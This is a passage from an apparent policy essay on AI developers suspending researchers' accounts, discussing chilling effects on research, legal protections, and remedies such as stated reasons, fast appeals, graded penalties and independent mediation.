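The evidence that such suspensions discourage research consists mostly of individual cases and interviews. Harrington and Vermeulen themselves think that enforcement rates are quite low. But low rates don't settle whether suspensions discourage research, just as few recorded breaches don't show good compliance, because much can go unrecorded. For example, no statistics count the doctoral student who drops a study for fear of losing the account she needs for her thesis.

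Legal threats probably matter less to researchers than losing their accounts. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the federal hacking law, which *Van Buren* had already narrowed. Harrington and Vermeulen still think the remaining uncertainty discourages researchers. In 2024, only two of the six companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had explicitly promised to protect good-faith security researchers. Such promises don't clearly cover researchers who study model bias.

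The developers can fairly reply that they can't read intentions from a prompt, and that if they waited for a hearing before every suspension, a thief with a stolen login could carry on for days. They also have reason to keep some of their checks secret, since a fraudster who learned why an application failed could fix it. OpenAI has answered the charge of favouritism by widening access. "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers," Matin told reporters in April, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

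Wider access doesn't remove the provider's discretion. OpenAI says it evaluates Daybreak requests partly on the applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which leaves plenty of room for judgement. The programme is also for cybersecurity, so a sociologist who wants to test a chatbot for racist answers would need some other arrangement.

### Reasons, appeals and smaller penalties

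The simplest remedy is to tell people why they lost access. Developers can more easily justify secrecy about identity checks than about misconduct. A developer could tell a researcher that a session on 3 May went beyond the approved project without revealing how its detector works. The notice should also distinguish a lapsed plan from an alleged breach.

Harrington and Vermeulen recommend fast-track appeals for researchers, and the speed matters as much as the right to appeal. In the earlier example of a small programme with two false alarms a day, suspending someone at every alarm and taking three days to hear each appeal would leave about six innocent people locked out at any time. If a reviewer decided each appeal within an hour, there would usually be none. The reviewer would also need the power to reverse the suspension. OpenAI's Support staff, by comparison, can't reverse verification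 results.

Smaller penalties would make errors less harmful. OpenAI already applies some to individual requests, which its systems may block, slow down or send to a fallback model. Penalties for members might similarly start with a warning, then move to a pause on one project or a move to a lower tier, and end with expulsion. Statistics Denmark adopted a graded scheme after years of cutting off access for whole institutions over a first mistake. A developer could reserve immediate suspension for activity that might do serious harm within hours.

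A developer can arrange in advance for approved tests not to trigger a suspension. At a public event at the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference, several companies supplied models through special interfaces that wouldn't ban people for inappropriate prompts. The organisers limited the potential damage by having participants use secure laptops and giving them a process for reporting what they found. The professor's team could get the same protection from an agreement that listed its planned tests and exempted them from automatic suspension.

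None of this fully solves the problem of a developer suspending a critic and then hearing the appeal itself. Harrington and Vermeulen want an independent body to mediate researchers' access. That body would need funding, and it would need to see the relevant logs, including prompts that the developer considers dangerous. The developer could still suspend accounts immediately, as long as the body decided within a few days whether to uphold each suspension.
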